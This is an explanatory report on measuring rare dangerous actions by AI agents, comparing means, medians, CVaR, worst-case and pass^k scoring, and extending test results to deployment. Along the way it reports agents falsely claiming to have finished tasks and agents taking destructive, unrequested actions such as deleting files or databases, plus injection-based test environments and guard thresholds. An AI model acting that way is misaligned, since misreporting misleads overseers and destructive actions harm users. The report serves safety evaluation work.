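# Measuring rare dangerous actions by AI agents: averages, worst cases and extreme value methods

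## What does a safety evaluation of an AI agent measure?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Developers test agents before release by running them on prepared tasks and scoring how dangerous their actions were. Most runs are harmless. The runs that matter most, in which an agent deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch or attacks another system, may occur once in many thousands, so a test of a few hundred runs will usually contain none of them. To estimate the rate of such events, researchers have borrowed statistical methods that hydrologists use for floods and insurers use for very large claims. Whether those methods work here depends a good deal on how developers score each run and how they combine the scores into a single number.

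### Agents and episodes

Definitions of "agent" vary, but nearly all of them include tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) adds memory and a way to perceive the surroundings. In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. The model issues a tool call, the environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose its next call. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of tool use in such a multi-turn feedback loop.

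An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. If the task is to book a flight, the agent receives the customer's instruction, then makes tool calls (search for flights, check the fare rules, charge the card) and receives an observation after each one. When it stops, the episode has a final state, in which the airline's database either holds a reservation or does not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome because an agent can write that it has booked the flight when no reservation exists. Such false claims are common, so an evaluator who trusted the agent's closing message would get many episodes wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, averaged over 16 models, agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of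 runs on the plain version of the tasks and in 61.4% when several hazards were present together.

### From a record to a harm score

A harm score is a number an evaluator gives an episode to rate how dangerous the agent's actions were. In this report, higher scores mean more dangerous actions, although on many published scales they mean safer ones.

The simplest method is to apply a rule to the log of tool calls. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) records every call to a tool on a list of unsafe tools and reports the share of episodes with at least one such call. Another method checks the final state of the environment. For *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) built 356 tasks with real tools inside a sandbox and wrote a script for each that inspects the files, databases and websites after the agent stops. The script returns 1 if, for example, a protected file is missing,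 and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can also give the whole transcript to a second language model, the judge, to label. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks surveyed by Li, Fung and colleagues, 28 use rules or state checks, seven use a judge, four combine the two and one relies on rubrics written by people.

These two methods measure slightly different things. A state check cannot detect a failed attempt, and a judge may overlook one damaging command in a long transcript. Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied both to the same episodes. Among episodes in which the agent reached the hazard, the judge marked 65.8% of GPT-4o's as unsafe and the scripts marked 32.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4 both methods gave 49.06%, but the two totals included some different episodes, because in about 15% of tasks the judge had passed an episode in which the script found actual damage.

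The restriction to episodes that reached the hazard also matters. In roughly 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed earlier, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. A script alone would score all of those tasks as safe. Some of the apparent safety would then be due to incompetence, and that part will probably shrink as agents improve.

Most harm scores are binary, recording only whether a violation occurred. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, many of them for text-only models, and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of results that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Binary scores are easy to check, but they count a minor policy breach the same as a wiped disk,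 and they give a zero to every episode without a violation, including those that came close to disaster.

Graded scores keep some of that information. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium and high severity. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of single tool calls from 1 to 10. *MemRiskBench* (2026) scores each episode by the fraction of required checks it passes, but an episode has only one to three checks, so only five values are possible. Yu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether neighbouring levels on such scales stand for equal increments of harm. A 10 may not be twice as bad as a 5, for example. This uncertainty affects any average of the scores, and has an even greater effect on attempts to extend a curve past the highest score seen.

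### Three places where scores are combined

An aggregation rule turns many scores into one reported figure. Aggregation happens at three levels, and the choice of rule at any of them can reveal or hide a rare dangerous action.

An evaluator has to combine the steps of an episode into one score. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) gives an episode zero, the worst possible score, if the agent takes a single forbidden action, even if it finishes the task. Rabanser and colleagues score a run by its most severe violation. Scoring an episode by its worst step seems right for damage that later good behaviour does not repair, but it can miss harm that comes only from a combination of steps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw agents take individually safe steps that added up to an unsafe result.

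Longer episodes also give an agent more chances to make an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that if each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. Real steps are not independent. The same paper cites repeated runs of one benchmark in which a departure from the usual sequence of calls was associated with a 22.7-point increase in departures at the next call.

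The same agent can complete a task properly on one run and fail badly on the next, even with the same instruction. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. Engineers summarise repeated runs in two standard ways, which Anthropic explains for success rates. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%, so it has about a 58% chance of failing at least once in three runs. For harm scores, an evaluator can likewise report the mean over the repeats or the highest score, known as worst-of-k.

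The last level is the benchmark as a whole, where the usual figure is a mean over tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that this mean can estimate how the system performs on this fixed set of tasks or how it would perform on the larger population of similar tasks. The uncertainty is wider for the larger population because the benchmark's tasks are only a sample of it. NIST also recommends separating variation between tasks from variation across repeated runs of one task. This matters for safety because a violation rate of 1% could mean that every task goes wrong once in a hundred runs, or that one task in a hundred goes wrong every time. A developer can find and fix a single bad task fairly quickly, but failures spread across all tasks are much harder to locate.

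Rabanser and colleagues combine frequency and severity by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations. One violation of severity 1.0 in 100 tasks gives 0.01, as do four violations of severity 0.25. They leave this result out of their overall reliability score and treat safety as a separate constraint because, they argue, violations are a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. The tail is the part of the distribution that contains the rare, highest harm scores. Other measures focus on it, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean harm score of the worst 1% (or another chosen fraction) of episodes.

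### From the evaluation set to deployment

All of these figures describe an evaluation set, the limited number of episodes that a developer scores before release. People want to know about deployment, the far larger number of episodes that run in real use. For example, the benchmark of Vijayvargiya and colleagues has 356 tasks. Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, and that was only a sample of the sessions in the period.

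Safety tests also differ from real use in content. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start from the ideal case, in which the developer draws test inputs from the same distribution as real use and labels each session 0 or 1. Safety benchmarks seldom look like that, because their designers fill them with tempting or hostile situations. A violation rate of 50% on such a benchmark therefore does not mean that half of all real sessions go wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this by multiplying the failure rate on a type of request by how often that type occurs in practice. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a chat model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of the benchmark prompts about self-harm. Such requests made up about 0.05% of a large collection of real conversations, so the estimated rate of these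 failures in real use is about 1 in 100,000 queries.

A rate of that size is negligible for one episode. Let p be the probability that a single episode contains the dangerous event, so the probability that it does not is 1−p. If episodes are independent, the probability that n of them all pass without the event is (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one event is 1−(1−p)^n. With p = 1 in 100,000, the formula gives the following:

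| Episodes (n) | Expected number of events (n × p) | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 99.995% |

An evaluation of 1,000 episodes would therefore miss the event 99 times in 100, while a deployment of a million episodes would almost certainly include it, probably several times. The agent is the same in every row. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) stress in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this happens even when test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so a more realistic benchmark does not remove the problem. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that when tests of dangerous capabilities find nothing, the result is evidence about single attempts, whereas the risk in deployment concerns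 a whole campaign of attempts.

The formula assumes that every input is equally likely to provoke the event and that events are independent. Because inputs differ, Jones and colleagues replace (1−p)^n with a product in which each input has its own probability. The independence assumption is more doubtful. If one faulty update affects thousands of sessions on the same afternoon, events cluster. For a given average rate, the chance of seeing no events is then higher than the formula gives, and the bad days have more events.

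### Why actions raise the stakes

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that produces an offensive sentence once in 100,000 replies, but a filter or a reader can often stop that sentence from causing harm. Li, Fung and colleagues observe that nobody can filter an email after an agent has sent it, or a payment after it has gone through, and that an agent can compound the damage over a sequence of calls. This is a difference of degree, because a chatbot also can't take back instructions for making a poison once it has given them to a user.

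Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and found that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, which should prevent some mistakes. That protection may weaken, however. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure occurs.

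A developer can reasonably wait for the first case of a reversible failure, then repair the damage and fix the cause. The damage from an irreversible failure can't be repaired, so the developer needs to know before release how likely it is to happen at least once. Estimating this from an evaluation set alone raises the questions of which way of combining scores lets a rare dangerous episode show in the reported figure, and whether a few hundred or a few thousand episodes can reveal the rate of an event that none of them contained.

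## What do the mean, the median and the worst case each show and hide?

The same harm scores can make an agent look safe or dangerous, depending on how the scores are combined. Suppose an evaluator runs two agents for 1,000 episodes each and scores the harm in each episode from 1 (negligible) to 100 (a wiped production database). Agent A is often slightly careless, so half its episodes score 2 and the other half score 4. Agent B scores 1 in 998 episodes and 100 in the other two.

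| Measure | What it gives | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total harm divided by the number of episodes | 3 | 1.198 |
| Median | Harm in the middle episode, after sorting | 3 | 1 |
| 10% trimmed mean | Mean after dropping the highest and lowest tenth | 3 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | The score that 99% of episodes do not exceed | 4 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Mean of the 100 worst episodes | 4 | 2.98 |
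| CVaR, worst 5% | Mean of the 50 worst episodes | 4 | 4.96 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | Mean of the 10 worst episodes | 4 | 20.8 |
| Worst case | The highest score | 4 | 100 |
| Exceedance rate | Share of episodes scoring 50 or more | 0 | 0.2% |

B looks safer on the first five rows and A on the last four. All the figures are correct, but they describe different features of the same scores, so an evaluator who publishes only one of them is choosing which agent looks safer.

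The figures in the table also depend on the evaluator having seen both of B's failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 in 1,000 and the evaluator runs only 100 episodes. The probability that all 100 pass is 0.998^100, or about 82%. The mean, the median, the CVaR and the worst case are then all 1, because every score is 1, and choosing a better measure helps only if the data include a dangerous episode. Even a new run of 1,000 episodes would show no failures about 13.5% of the time. A run without failures does put an upper bound on the failure rate, but with 100 episodes that bound is rather high.

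### What the mean measures

Multiplying the mean harm per episode by the number of episodes gives a forecast of total harm. A million episodes with A would produce about 3 million units of harm, and a million with B about 1.2 million. If a unit is a real loss, such as a dollar or an hour of repair work, and the developer can absorb an occasional large loss, B is the better agent. An insurer with many thousands of policies reasons the same way. When harm is measured in real losses, the mean is the right measure for deciding which agent will do less damage overall, provided the sample is large enough to contain the rare losses in roughly their true proportion.

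Harm scores rarely work like dollars, however. The scale in the example stops at 100, so a wiped database counts only 25 times as much as one of A's careless episodes. The two means would be equal only if each of B's failures scored 1,001. A company that lost its production database might well rate the loss higher than that. In that case, the capped scale, rather than the averaging, makes B's low mean misleading.

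A limit on the mean also permits severe failures more often than one might expect. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this for language models that developers retrain on new data, where harm means a loss of safe behaviour relative to the original model. In the proof, a fraction α of cases have a harm just above some unacceptable level τ, and the rest have a harm of zero. The mean is then just over ατ, so it can stay within any limit larger than ατ. For example, an agent could meet the requirement "mean harm below 3" while nearly 6% (3/50) of its episodes scored above 50.

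The mean does limit how common high scores can be. If no score is negative, Markov's inequality says that the share of scores at or above a given level cannot exceed the mean divided by that level. B's true mean is 1.198, so at most about 1.2% of its scores can be 100. The actual rate is 0.2%, so the bound is loose. It also applies only to the true mean, and an evaluator with 100 episodes of B cannot get a figure close to 1.198. The calculated mean will usually be exactly 1, or 1.99 if there is one failure.

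*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that work in many steps. If an extreme cost C occurs with small probability ε and all other costs are almost zero, the expected cost is about εC, which can be small even when C is very large. The paper concludes that a limit on expected cost leaves rare disasters uncontrolled, and that a limit tight enough to control them would also restrict much ordinary, harmless work.

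### A mean inside a safety score

Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score separate so that averaging will not obscure rare violations, but the score itself depends on an average. It is one minus the product of the frequency of violations and their mean severity. Because an episode without a violation has a severity of zero, that product equals the mean severity over all episodes. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. That agent's safety score is 0.99 out of 1.

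Keeping this number separate prevents good consistency or robustness from hiding poor safety, but an agent's harmless episodes can still hide its catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues take the product from a classical engineering definition of risk, and it is a reasonable choice for comparing expected harm. But their scale treats the most severe violation as equal to four minor ones, which few people would accept if the severe violation were a leak of customers' bank details.

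Rabanser and colleagues also publish the two factors separately, which helps, but the severity factor can fall when an agent does more harm. Suppose one agent commits a single violation of severity 1.0, so its mean severity per violation is 1.0. If a second agent commits the same violation and nine minor ones of severity 0.25 each, its mean is only 0.325. Readers need both factors to see that the second agent did more harm. They would learn more from a count of violations at each level of severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also chart for one of their two benchmarks.

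Older safety-critical industries set targets for how often failures of a given severity may occur. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This is the exceedance rate in the last row of the table, with a catastrophe level as the threshold instead of 50. The rate is easy to interpret, and smooth flights cannot cancel out a crash, though they do enter the denominator. For agents, however, an evaluator would need an enormous number of episodes to estimate such a rate by counting.

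### Harm per step and harm per episode

An average also depends on its denominator. An evaluator can divide harmful actions by the number of steps or by the number of episodes, and when episodes are long, the rate per step can be low while the rate per episode is high. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any limit α on the step rate and any larger probability p of harm per episode. If episodes are at least 1/α steps long, an agent can keep the step rate in every episode at or below α and still cause harm in a share p of all episodes.

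For example, if every episode lasts 100 steps and 30% of episodes end with one harmful action, the harmful share of steps is 1% in those episodes and zero in the rest. A guard that enforces "no more than 1% harmful steps" would never intervene, even though 30% of episodes end in damage. In longer episodes, the same harmful action would be an even smaller share, because each harmless file read or search adds to the step count.

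The same researchers checked this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment in which hidden instructions in tool results are meant to redirect an agent from its task. They used 984 episodes for each of two small models and repeatedly split them into halves, one to set a guard's stopping threshold and one to test it. When they set the threshold by the step rate, that rate stayed within its limit, but the share of episodes with harm exceeded that limit. At three of the four settings they display, that share was the same to three decimal places as with no guard (0.133, 0.133 and 0.225). When they set the threshold by the share of episodes with harm, that share stayed within the limits on average.

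The experiment does not isolate the effect of the denominator, because the guard based on steps also saw less of the agent's history, but the proof does not depend on the experiment. If one action can do irreversible damage, the rate should be per episode, per user or per day of operation rather than per step, because 99 harmless steps before a data leak do not reduce the harm to the person whose data the agent leaked.

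### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two. It describes a typical episode, but the scores above the middle can rise by any amount without changing it. Agent B could wipe the database in 499 of its 1,000 episodes and still have a median of 1. This is a severe limitation for safety, because every failure of interest here occurs in far fewer than half of episodes.

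Comparing the median with the mean can at least show that the scores are lopsided. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gives safety scores for 20 chat models in ten areas of risk, with higher scores meaning safer. The mean was 73.2% and the median 82.2%. The lowest scores, in areas such as sexual content and impersonation, went down to 8.7% and were common enough to pull the mean nine points below the median. B's failures are so rare that its mean and median differ by only 0.198.

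Many evaluators test only an agent's most typical behaviour, because they run the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, object that developers almost never deploy agents this way. In real use the software picks at random among likely continuations, so the same request can lead to different actions from one run to the next. Training makes refusal the usual response to a dangerous request, so the unsafe sequences tend to be unlikely ones, which a greedy run leaves out.

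Trimmed means are a compromise between the mean and the median. The evaluator discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how the wording of prompts affects models that read images, uses a 10% trimmed mean to limit the influence of outliers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), a paper on comparing game-playing programs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which trims more by dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

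Ordinary benchmarking has good reasons to limit the influence of extreme scores. Researchers who train game-playing programs often have only three to ten runs, and one very high score on one game can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues resampled 100 runs of each of five methods and found that medians varied so much that reliable comparisons required 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean varied less and detected a real improvement with fewer runs. *FLARE* (2026), which compares models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the median for a similar reason. On one family of tasks, rankings by the median correlated at 0.83 with the reference ranking, while rankings by the mean reached at most 0.45 because a few anomalous scores distorted the mean.

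All these methods treat extreme scores as noise, but in a safety evaluation the extreme scores are what we want to measure. A 10% trimmed mean discards the 100 highest of B's 1,000 scores, including the two for wiped databases, and returns exactly 1. It would still return 1 if B wiped the database 100 times, and an interquartile mean would still return 1 if B did so 250 times.

*SUN* (2026), a paper on training programs to explore mazes and other environments, gives a real example of this. One version of the method collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes. The interquartile mean ranked it second, because the trimming had removed the collapsed runs. By the median, it ranked fifth on how much of the environments it covered. A median usually hides rare failures, but this one was apparently taken over the averages for each environment, which the collapsed runs had already lowered. Taking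 the mean within each task and then the median across tasks will therefore give a different answer from taking a single median over all episodes.

### The worst case

The worst case is the highest harm score in the set. It is the only measure in the table that shows a single catastrophe at full size, however many harmless episodes surround it. It also points to a specific episode that engineers can read and a cause they can often fix. This is valuable for irreversible actions, because one occurrence proves that the agent can take them.

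The worst case is a flawed summary of risk, partly because it can only stay the same or rise as the evaluator adds episodes. For B, the probability that the worst case is 100 is about 18% after 100 episodes, 86% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000, even though the agent is the same each time. A developer who tests less will therefore tend to publish a better worst case. If one company ran A for 1,000 episodes and another ran B for 100, their worst cases would most likely be 4 and 1, so B would look safer even though it is the agent that wipes databases.

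Agarwal and colleagues found the same distortion in reverse, in results where higher scores are better. Some researchers had published a program's highest score during training or over several runs, while others had published its average score at the end. One method, CURL, appeared to beat another, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by the rule used for CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results, so the choice of rule affected the scores more than the choice of method did.

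The worst case also depends on a single judgement. Suppose a judge model labels a harmless episode as catastrophic once in 1,000 times. In a run of 1,000 harmless episodes, the chance of at least one such error is about 63%, and a single error sets the worst case to its maximum. The judge may also miss the only real catastrophe in the set, which matters just as much. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found disagreements between judges and scripts, which suggests that neither kind of error is unusual. A person should read the top-scoring episodes before the worst case is published, which is feasible because there are few of them.

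The worst case doesn't show how often an agent does something dangerous. An agent that wipes the database twice in 1,000 episodes and one that does so 998 times both score 100. The problem is worse on a binary scale, where any agent with at least one violation gets the maximum score. In a large enough evaluation, that may be every agent. The highest observed score may also be lower than the highest possible score, and estimating the chance of higher scores requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

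### High quantiles and CVaR

A high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, is much less sensitive to the length of a run than the worst case is. More episodes make the estimate more precise but don't steadily raise it. A high quantile also suits rules that limit how often serious harm occurs. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the limit on average harm with a limit on the share of cases whose harm passes a threshold. In their main experiments that limit is 5%, which amounts to requiring that the 95th percentile stay below the threshold.

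A quantile, however, ignores how large the scores above it are. B's 99th percentile is 1, because its failures are the highest-scoring 0.2% of episodes. It would still be 1 if those failures scored a million. An evaluator could use the 99.9th percentile, which is 100 for B, but in a set of 1,000 episodes that depends on the top one or two scores, so it has most of the weaknesses of the worst case.

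CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a continuous distribution, it equals (1/α) times the integral of the quantile function from 1−α to 1. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards a single episode it becomes the worst case. CVaR depends on how bad failures are, unlike a quantile, and on how often they happen, unlike the worst case. If B had four failures instead of two, its CVaR for the worst 5% would rise from 4.96 to 8.92.

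The result depends heavily on α. For the worst 5%, B scores 4.96 and A scores 4. B looks only slightly worse, mostly because its two catastrophes are averaged with 48 harmless episodes. If the catastrophes scored 75 instead of 100, B's CVaR would be 3.96 and it would look slightly safer. With the original scores, A looks safer if the tail contains fewer than 66 of the 1,000 episodes (6.6%), and B does if it contains more.

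*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one model to adopt different levels of caution, reports that no field using CVaR has a universally accepted procedure for choosing the fraction α. It is sensible to fix α before the test and to publish CVaR for several values. α should be near the rate of the events that matter, but the evaluator then needs enough data. The worst 1% of 1,000 episodes contains ten scores, but the worst 1% of 100 contains only one, so CVaR equals the worst case.

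Pan and colleagues avoid a sharp cut by using a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles in the tail. The weights add up to one and grow towards the extreme end. CVaR is the special case with equal weights. Increasing weights give the worst outcomes more influence within the tail, but the evaluator has to justify a whole curve of weights instead of one fraction, and the same few episodes still determine most of the answer.

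### Repeated runs of one task

Worst-of-k takes the worst result from a fixed number of runs per task, such as five, so no agent gains an advantage from a shorter test. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced a related measure for task success called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, this is 15/28, or about 54%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

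An evaluator can adapt it to safety by counting runs without a violation as successes. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that an ordinary request would lead to harm, reports the share of tasks on which none of five attempts contained a violation. An attempt in which the agent stops and asks the user counts as safe if the agent had done nothing harmful first. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses the complement, the share of test configurations that fail at least once in k runs, and finds that it rises for every model as k increases. Some increase is inevitable because extra runs can only add failures, so the informative part is the size of the increase.

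*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents under attack, with four runs of each combination of a task and the software around the model. Attacks compromised 46.0% of combinations at least once in one run, 51.0% in two, 53.4% in three and 55.0% in four. If every combination had an independent 46% chance of being compromised in each run, the figure for four runs would have been about 91%. The small rise means that most combinations either failed nearly every time or held up nearly every time. Testing these agents on new tasks would therefore probably reveal more than repeating the same ones. Four clean runs still do not prove that a combination is safe, a caveat included in the benchmark's documentation.

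Agents with the same average can differ a great deal in how consistently they pass the same task. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which measures success at auditing tasks and not safety, Kimi K3 passed 29% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%, but their estimated chances of passing all eight attempts were 0% and 18%. Gemini's successes were concentrated on tasks it could do every time, while Kimi's were scattered. GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of single attempts and had an estimated 13% chance of passing all eight. If these were safety results, Kimi and Gemini would have almost the same mean violation rate, but a user who repeated one task every day would have very different chances of avoiding a violation with each.

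Results also depend on whether an agent must succeed on every attempt or on at least one. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on only about 36%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes the first figure as a test of whether retrying can make up for a failure and the second as a test of whether success is reproducible. Only the second makes sense for safety, because a safe second attempt does not restore the files that the first one deleted.

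Milletarì and Kundu also show that an average over tasks can understate the chance of repeated success. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average is 35%. Squaring that average gives about a 12% chance of two successes in a row, but the correct figure for a randomly chosen task is 19%, because the easier tasks account for most of the repeated successes. They add that this kind of analysis doesn't replace measuring how severe the failures are. An evaluator can include severity in pass^k by counting only violations above a chosen level.

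An evaluator who reads pass^k as the probability that k future attempts at a task will all succeed must assume that the attempts are independent and follow the same distribution. *Bank-World* (2026) states this assumption for its banking tasks. An outage or a shared memory that affects several attempts at once would violate it.

A small k is not enough to detect very rare failures reliably. If Agent B's failures are equally likely on every task, it has about a 1% chance of failing in five runs, so its average worst-of-5 score is about 1.99, compared with 3.94 for A. B would look safer than A until k reached 16. Worst-of-k is good at finding tasks on which an agent fails perhaps one time in five or ten. It usually misses failures that occur once in many thousands of runs, unless they are concentrated on a few of the benchmark's tasks.

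### Do the rankings change in practice?

Two studies of real models, three years apart, compared averages with measures of the worst results. The earlier, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), used a method from investment theory to compare 12 chat models on 5,000 instructions. It combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score for each answer. Flan-T5, an early Google model, came sixth by mean win rate, the usual leaderboard figure, which measures how often a model beats the others. It came close to last by the measures that took account of the worst answers. A win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous answer equally, so a model that wins often can still fail very badly.

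Nitsure and colleagues prefer to compare models by second-order stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if its CVaR is at least as good for every fraction α, from the worst cases up to the full set. Anyone who prefers better outcomes and dislikes risk should then choose the dominant model, however cautious they are. They also used a stricter, first-order version, which requires every quantile to be at least as good.

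Neither version can rank agents A and B. B has lower harm at almost every quantile but much higher harm at the highest ones, and the order by CVaR changes at 6.6%. People with different attitudes to rare disasters can reasonably disagree about which agent is safer. Such crossings seem common. Agarwal and colleagues observe that strict dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. Nitsure and colleagues still obtain a ranking by measuring how far each model falls short of dominating the others.

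Tail measures do not always change the result. In a second test, Nitsure and colleagues had five open models complete toxic and harmless prompts, collecting about 200,000 completions per model. The rankings by first-order and second-order dominance agreed, with few exceptions.

The later study, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on collecting trade records from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading rows. The scores measure how accurate the final records are, so the worst case is the lowest score. Each of eight models made 50 runs, ten on each of five tasks. The table shows three of the models, with CVaR for the worst 20% of runs.

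| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst case | Share of runs at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | not given | 0.00 | 48% |

Measures other than the mean can rank models differently from the mean and from each other. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have practically equal means. Haiku, the smaller model, is clearly better on CVaR and the worst case, but GPT-5 has more runs at 0.9 or above, so a user who needs very accurate records might still prefer GPT-5.

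The figures also show that the worst case can depend on a few runs. GPT-5's ten worst runs average 0.720, so their scores add up to 7.2. No run can score above 1, so at most two of the ten scored zero, and the worst case of 0.00 comes from one or two runs in 50. With so few zeros, another 50 runs could easily give a noticeably different rate of total failure, but the existing runs would still show that it is possible.

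Examining GPT-4o's worst case revealed a specific cause of failure. The model failed completely on some runs of a task with duplicate records and succeeded completely on others. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times and found that the outcome depended entirely on whether the model ever changed a faulty request for page 0 of the data, which it did in all 14 successful runs and none of the 16 failures. An average score would have hidden this split and made the model look moderately good at removing duplicates.

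These differences became visible only after Zhang and colleagues changed the benchmark. In the original version, fixed software around the model handled the errors, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, and the scoring program checked the form of the submission but not the data. On the task with duplicates, all seven models they compared scored 0.987 on every run. An invented set of records received the same score as the correct one. The mean, the CVaR and the worst case of those scores are all 0.987, so none of them would have revealed the problem with GPT-4o.

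## What do published evaluations of current agents report, and what have they missed?

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The company may combine scores differently for each test. Anthropic's 2026 documents are useful for examining the effect of those choices because the company also searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts that year and found harmful actions that its tests had not predicted. The documents repeatedly mention Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

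### Mean scores, shares and risk ratings

In an automated behavioural audit, one language model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom run evaluations of this kind. If one transcript in 1,000 scored 10 because the agent deleted a customer's backups, and the rest scored 1, the mean would be 1.009, which a chart with one decimal place would show as 1.0.

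Reporting the share of scores above a threshold works slightly better than reporting an average. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic does this for the part of the Mythos 5.2 audit that examines the model's internal activity, giving the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. The deleted backups would then appear as 0.1% even if every other score were mild, but they would count the same as a transcript that scored 6.

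A chart of individual results keeps more information. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a plot of reckless tool use against deception. The new model's results cluster at 1 to 2 on both scales, while those of the older Opus 4.6 range up to 8 or 9. A single result that was severe on both scales would be visible on such a plot, and a reader could ask about it.

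The same summary reports that, in tests in a coding tool where the evaluator had written the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview was destructive in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. These tests are useful for comparing two models, but one additional destructive action barely changes rates this high. In 1,000 tests, it would raise the rate from 20.0% to 20.1%, whether the agent had removed one folder or a whole server.

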